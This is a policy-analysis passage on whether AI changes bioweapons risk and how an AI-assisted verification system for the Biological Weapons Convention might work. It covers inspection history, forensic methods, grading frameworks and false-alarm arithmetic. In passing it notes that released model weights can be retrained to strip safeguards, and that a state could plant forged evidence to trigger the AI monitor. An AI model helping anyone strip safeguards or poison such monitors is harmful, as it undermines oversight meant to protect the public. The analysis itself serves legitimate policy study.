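These safeguards work only while the company controls the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy without monitoring and retrain it to remove restrictions. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools that assessors judged potentially dangerous were fully open source.

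Guerra and her colleagues at RAND propose nine overlapping controls because no single one would be enough. Their report sorts possible attackers into six types, from a poorly funded individual to a state with research nearly as advanced as America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes filters on biological design tools, checks before DNA synthesis and better disease surveillance among its priorities.

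Several of the nine defences would weaken if the United States adopted them alone, because a buyer could order from a company in a country with looser rules. The treaty could help even without inspectors. Giordano wants its parties to agree on specific benchmarks for national laws and laboratory security, with help for poorer states, and on common standards for DNA screening. This would make Article IV more demanding, but it would involve checking whether governments regulate their own laboratories and companies properly, a different task from searching for secret weapons.

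### Less to count and inspect

Arms inspectors usually count missiles, weigh nuclear material or compare a factory with its declaration. Giordano argues that a biological weapon may now be "a workflow of data and design tools", together with DNA synthesis, repeated experiments and production, rather than a discrete object. A state could keep its designs on a server, buy materials from several suppliers and send some of its experiments to contract laboratories abroad. Someone who saw only one of these activities might think it innocent.

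Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing biology with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can account for the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs, but digital files and living organisms are far harder to track. They therefore call verification design, rather than prohibition alone, "the central unsolved problem". They leave open whether anyone can verify biological designs and the abilities of AI models at all.

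Progress in designing viruses with AI is easy to overstate. In September 2025, King and colleagues posted a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which Chan and colleagues summarise. King's team used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, James Lewis wrote on 31 August that American researchers had designed new viruses with AI for the first time earlier that month, but they had done so almost a year before.

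Lewis is right that these viruses attack only bacteria. The researchers also started from a small and familiar virus, and a later analysis found that such designs stayed close to known viruses. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it works. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra still thinks governments should build up their defences before AI reaches that point.

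To turn a design into a weapon its armed forces can rely on, a state also has to make the agent, test it, produce enough of it and find a way to deliver it. This takes people, equipment and buildings, which spies or inspectors may notice. The physical work is still a substantial barrier. Automated laboratories may reduce the number of people needed, and Chan and colleagues expect the barrier to fall as these laboratories improve.

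This argument is also in tension with the claim that the treaty needs verification. If there is less to inspect, inspectors would find less, so their absence would matter less than it did in the age of large factories. Mahley used a version of this reasoning in 2001 to reject inspections altogether. Anyone who uses it to support verification has to describe a different kind of system, one that examines what a laboratory does as well as what it holds.

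### Whether AI changes the reasons not to attack

Lewis doubts that AI changes the most important facts about biological weapons. He describes these weapons as "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. He argues that AI may help someone design a more sophisticated weapon but does not remove these problems or the reasons for holding back.

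Some parts of Lewis's argument are less convincing than others. The claim that the weapons are easy to create fits badly with the laboratory trial, in which more than nine out of ten novices failed at a much simpler task. Lewis also writes that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

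His point about disincentives is strongest for governments, which have populations to protect and can expect retaliation. Even so, the Soviet leadership built an enormous arsenal that it never used in war. Such an arsenal is dangerous because there could be an accident, someone could steal from it, or a later leader might decide to use it. The disincentives are weaker for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and does not expect to survive. The RAND analysts consider ideologically driven groups hard to deter but easier to disrupt.

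Lewis also thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start negotiating limits on AI and biological weapons. An agreement would require the major powers to see the same danger and want to act on it, and he sees little sign of this in Moscow or Beijing. Every additional participant makes a deal harder, so he would begin with a small group that included China. The Working Group's experience supports his view that it is hard to get nearly 190 states to agree. But a deal among a few powers would not bind anyone else, and Lewis himself describes the task as finding what should supplement existing agreements such as the BWC.

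### Which risks verification could reduce

Verification could help most against state programmes, which governments still suspect each other of having. In its 2025 compliance report, the United States accused Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty, and Russia has made the same charge against the United States (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). All three are parties to the BWC. Independent investigators could examine such accusations and might clear an innocent state.

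AI gives governments a reason to take state bioweapons programmes more seriously. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively less from AI than novices, because states already employ experts. But they point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in a programme with specialist staff, its own data and advanced laboratories. If deterrence is the main defence against such a programme, as the RAND analysts believe, verification would help by making a cheating government more likely to be caught.

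Verification would have the best chance of detecting a programme as large as the Soviet one. A small team inside an ordinary research institute would be much harder to find, and AI may allow a government to achieve more with a team of that size. A verification agreement would also apply only to the states that joined it.

Verification could do very little about a lone attacker or a small independent group, however much AI helps them. It could do more if a government secretly supplied a terrorist group, because inspections of the government's laboratories would make it riskier for the government to do so. Verification might not catch a scientist who misused material from a legitimate laboratory. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax attacks happened this way, and blamed a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory. International inspectors could have visited that laboratory, found a lawful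 defensive programme and left without any reason to suspect him.

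## Could a new compliance mechanism work, and could AI help?

A compliance mechanism is only worth building if outsiders can find a biological weapons programme that a government is trying to hide. Inspectors tried to do this in Iraq and Russia in the 1990s, with very different powers in each.

### What inspectors found in Iraq and Russia

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country without warning, question officials, take samples and copy documents. They had helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq also could not freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied that it had disarmed. Few states would voluntarily accept such terms in a treaty.

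Even so, the inspectors needed four years to get Iraq to admit to an offensive programme. Iraqi officials first said they had done only defensive research. When inspectors visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, the officials told them it made animal feed. Trade records did much to discredit this account. They showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it.

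In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

The inspectors found it much harder to establish that the programme was over. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it could not produce the records to prove it, and the inspectors were still finding gaps in its account when they left in 1998. The United States and Britain cited such gaps when they invaded in 2003. American-led search teams then found no stockpiles.

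In Russia, the visitors depended on their hosts' consent. The 1992 agreement with Britain and the United States opened non-military biological sites in all three countries to visits and allowed interviews and sampling. British and American teams toured several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited Western sites, including a plant in Indiana that the US government had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs. The drug company Pfizer had later taken over the plant.

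The arrangement broke down because the three governments never agreed on rules for opening military sites, which was meant to be the next step. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity and wanted access to facilities in other countries as well, and the talks petered out in the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors never got into the Russian defence ministry's main biological laboratories, the sites that worried Western governments most, and better instruments would not have helped them get in.

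### What newer methods add

James Revill's *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) describes two kinds of method that the draft protocol's negotiators lacked but inspectors may now have. One is open-source analysis, the study of public material such as satellite images, scientific papers and company records. The other is microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's genome and chemical traces to work out where it came from. Open-source analysis can help inspectors search for a hidden programme, as trade records did in Iraq. Forensics needs a sample, so it is mostly useful after an outbreak or once inspectors are inside a building.

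Researchers at King's College London and VERTIC, a non-profit that specialises in verification, found that such methods can strengthen remote monitoring and make on-site analysis more reliable, but that no single measure can ensure compliance (Lentzos, 2025, *Statement on Biological Weapons*). The VEREX experts had concluded much the same three decades earlier.

The two organisations have also borrowed a technique from nuclear inspectors. They mapped the steps in hypothetical weapons programmes, from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon, then listed the traces each step might leave and asked which monitoring measures would detect them. UNIDIR (2026) reported that they found important gaps when they applied this method to the treaty's existing yearly reports. This is more useful than asking whether verification "works", because it shows which part of a programme a given measure would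 miss.

AI may also help inside factories. Researchers at two Hamburg universities are developing a system that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and raises an alarm if the fingerprint changes, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The system is meant to keep details of the process confidential, which would address the drug companies' main complaint in 2001. The work is still early, and a plant would have to agree to the monitoring.

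Routine inspections remain the most contentious option. Revill thinks some form of routine inspection may be technically possible, and notes that Russia and China have expressed support while the United States doubts its value. The number of possible sites is a serious problem. By his count, some 17,000 institutions published biology papers in 2022. Before the pandemic, the chemical weapons inspectorate carried out 241 inspections of industrial facilities a year. At that pace, visiting each institution once would take about 70 years. Most would be of no interest to inspectors, but someone would have to identify the ones that were.

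Limits on how much of an agent a laboratory may hold would not help inspectors much either, since a small culture grows so fast.

Cost is another issue. The nuclear inspectorate allocated more than $166 million to verification in 2022, and the chemical weapons inspectorate spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections. The BWC's entire budget for 2023 was $2.1 million.

Revill's own proposals are modest. He would have a new group of experts repeat VEREX's work with current technology. Meanwhile, interested countries from different regions could hold trial inspections and report what they learned, as governments did before they agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also wants early work with the pharmaceutical industry. He does not think any affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee detection, and he would judge a system by whether states would be safer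 inside it than outside it.

### A framework that grades states

The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, has published a more detailed design by Zakaria and Naik (2025), *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*. They argue that verification cannot give a yes or no answer because so much biology is dual use. They propose that the parties agree on signs of a possible weapons effort, such as unusual laboratory purchases or strange patterns of disease, and on steps every state should take to prevent one, such as screening DNA orders.

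A designated body would then compare each state's yearly BWC report with what the state tells the World Health Organization and the Security Council's 1540 committee, and with public information. Inspectors would visit sites, with tools such as portable DNA sequencers, only if evidence gathered remotely or another state's complaint justified it. Checks would be lighter in countries that do little biological research.

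The body would grade states on a five-step scale from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance", which is the grade for states that do not report at all. A low grade would normally lead to an offer of help, since many governments fall short for lack of money or staff. If a state made no progress for more than five years despite help, it might face a closer review and visits. States could appeal against their grades.

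This would help show which governments need help, and it resembles an NTI proposal for an outside assessment modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which visiting experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. But it would not be good at finding a secret weapons programme, because a government could earn a high rating by passing excellent laboratory safety laws and screening every DNA order while still running a military programme. Zakaria and Naik accept that their grades cannot establish a violation, and write that only an investigation of an outbreak can. A programme like the Soviet one would therefore not be investigated for as long as nothing escaped.

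Some of their warning signs are also very broad, such as sudden pressure on hospitals, new export controls and drastic new laws. In early 2020, much of the world would have shown all of these at once.

### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make countries obey the BWC, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the initiative, and the White House published no accompanying plan. In October, the United States encouraged other countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

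Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is and how it could help strengthen the treaty. DiNanno said AI could improve the yearly reports and help governments fill them in, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace who was behind it, and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said it could also "possibly support eventual verification measures".

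Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms control researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, was in the audience. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he complains that almost everything on DiNanno's list concerned national implementation or preparedness. When DiNanno turned to verification in his final paragraph, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. Speakers from three other US departments hardly discussed the subject. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that an AI system was effective and maintain confidence in it, and the panel avoided the question.

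Eleven days before the event, Lucas Fluegel had already argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that people were paying too much attention to the technical details. He agreed that AI could not solve the verification problem alone, but thought it mattered more that an American president had endorsed verification at all and that Russia, which often obstructs BWC meetings, had called the idea "brilliant". He wanted diplomats to keep Trump's attention by offering him something he might like, such as a programme to export American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and treaty reports.

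Fluegel was right that the speech created an opening, but the United States has done little with it in the negotiations. It submitted no working paper on the system to the December session, and in 2026 its delegates tried to narrow the remit of the proposed verification body. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues wrote that discussion of AI verification within the BWC was still exploratory. Fluegel's suggestion about treaty reports has held up better, since it does not depend on agreement about verification.

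### How an AI-assisted check would run

*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in the student-run Georgetown Security Studies Review, gives a fairly concrete sketch. The system would start with the yearly confidence-building measures, which arrive in several languages, some as scanned forms and some as free text. A language model could put them into a table so that analysts can compare them across years. The system would then add public records, including laws, budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, and look for changes or contradictions.

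Suppose a government laboratory that has published a dozen papers a year on plague suddenly stops, while its ministry begins to buy large fermenters. The country's reports for those years mention no change. The system would flag the laboratory, and an analyst would look for an innocent explanation. Perhaps the lead scientist retired and the fermenters are for a vaccine plant. If the analyst found none, the state would receive a notice with the reasons for the flag and have time to reply in writing. If another government was still dissatisfied after that, it could ask for consultations under Article V.

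Missing publications have revealed a secret weapons programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he was an expert who knew what research to expect in the journals.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a government could also use AI to compare its own draft report with last year's and with its national laws, then fix any mistakes before submitting it. Countries with few, overworked officials preparing these reports might welcome the help. Smith and colleagues found no sign that any government was using AI for its BWC reports yet.

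The Georgetown article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot without visits. The parties would add a few machine-readable fields to the report forms and update the website where states submit them. Small grants and translation would help poorer countries take part. At the end, the organisers would assess whether reports had become more complete, how many questions the flags had prompted and how states had resolved them, how many countries had joined, and whether participants found the process fair.

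Such a pilot would be cheap, and it would show whether states can tolerate questions from the AI system's operators. It would provide little evidence of whether the system can detect violations, because a government with a secret programme is unlikely to volunteer and none of the proposed measures of success concerns detection. The organisers could test detection separately by adding invented programmes to the data, based on the kind of step-by-step scenarios that VERTIC and King's have used, and counting how many the system finds.

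Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) set stricter conditions in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*. They want purpose-built, transparent systems that others can audit and that remain under human control throughout. They also think the results will be taken seriously only if many countries cooperate on the system and follow international standards. The Georgetown pilot would not meet the transparency condition, since its organisers would publish summaries of the findings but neither the code nor the models. However, a state that knew exactly what triggered a flag could avoid triggering one, which is a reason for secrecy. Experts from several countries could perhaps examine the system in confidence, as long as states trusted them.

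### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent facilities. In an invented example, a system screens 10,000 facilities, 5 of which are doing illicit work. It catches 90 per cent of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it flags about 100 innocent facilities and four or five illicit ones.

| | Illicit | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
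| Flagged | 4.5 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 9,895 | about 9,896 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The system would raise about 104 flags, of which only 4 or 5 (about 4 per cent) would be real. The other 100 would be lawful facilities flagged by mistake, and the system would flag them even if no illicit facilities existed. Lawful facilities outnumber illicit ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among lawful facilities produces more flags than all the illicit sites together.

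This would help a great deal in deciding where to look. An analyst would have about 104 places to examine instead of 10,000, and each would be about 86 times as likely to be illicit as one picked at random. A second check with the same error rates would cut the list to about 4 real cases and 1 false one. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both use the same public records. A visit or a laboratory sample would provide much more independent evidence, but the BWC has no way of requiring either.

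The assumed accuracy is probably too high as well. Engineers usually measure a system's error rates by testing it on known cases, but historians know of only a few dozen state programmes at most, and many of those ended before there was an internet to search. Nobody can yet say whether a real system would catch 90 per cent of illicit facilities or 10 per cent.

### Who would judge the results

Smith and colleagues doubt that the data are good enough, because social media posts, early drafts of papers and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread without context. They worry more about what would happen after an AI system flagged a concern. The BWC has no body that could assess the system's findings or hear a state's objections to them, and no agreed standards for choosing the data or testing the model. They warn that without these, AI could make disagreements worse.

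The errors would also be unevenly distributed among countries. A system would have more material to misinterpret from a country that publishes its budgets, tenders and research than from a secretive one. The Georgetown article warns that the system could over-flag open, mostly wealthy states and miss problems elsewhere. About two thirds of the yearly reports are closed to the public, so a system that used only the open ones would concentrate on governments that chose to be transparent. Access to the restricted reports would reduce this bias, but the parties would probably have to agree to it, and some might respond by reporting less.

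Someone could also feed the system false evidence. A government that wanted to smear a rival could spread forged purchase orders and invented witness accounts online, wait for the system to flag the rival's laboratories, and present the flag as neutral confirmation. Russia's accusations against Ukraine in 2022 failed to persuade the Security Council, but they might have sounded more convincing if an apparently impartial system had supported them. Human reviewers could catch some forgeries if they could trace every flag to its sources, which is one practical reason for the audits that Annett and colleagues want.

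For these reasons, it matters who runs the system. Many governments would not accept one controlled by the United States or a single company, however good it was. The Implementation Support Unit would be more acceptable, but it would need more staff and a new mandate. Zakaria and Naik's designated body, with its appeals process, would be better suited to the role, but the parties would have to agree by consensus to create and fund it.

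Nothing in the treaty prevents a government from running its own AI system on public data now and raising what it finds under Article V. But other states would treat the results like any other intelligence from an interested party, and the accused state could still block a finding at the consultative meeting.
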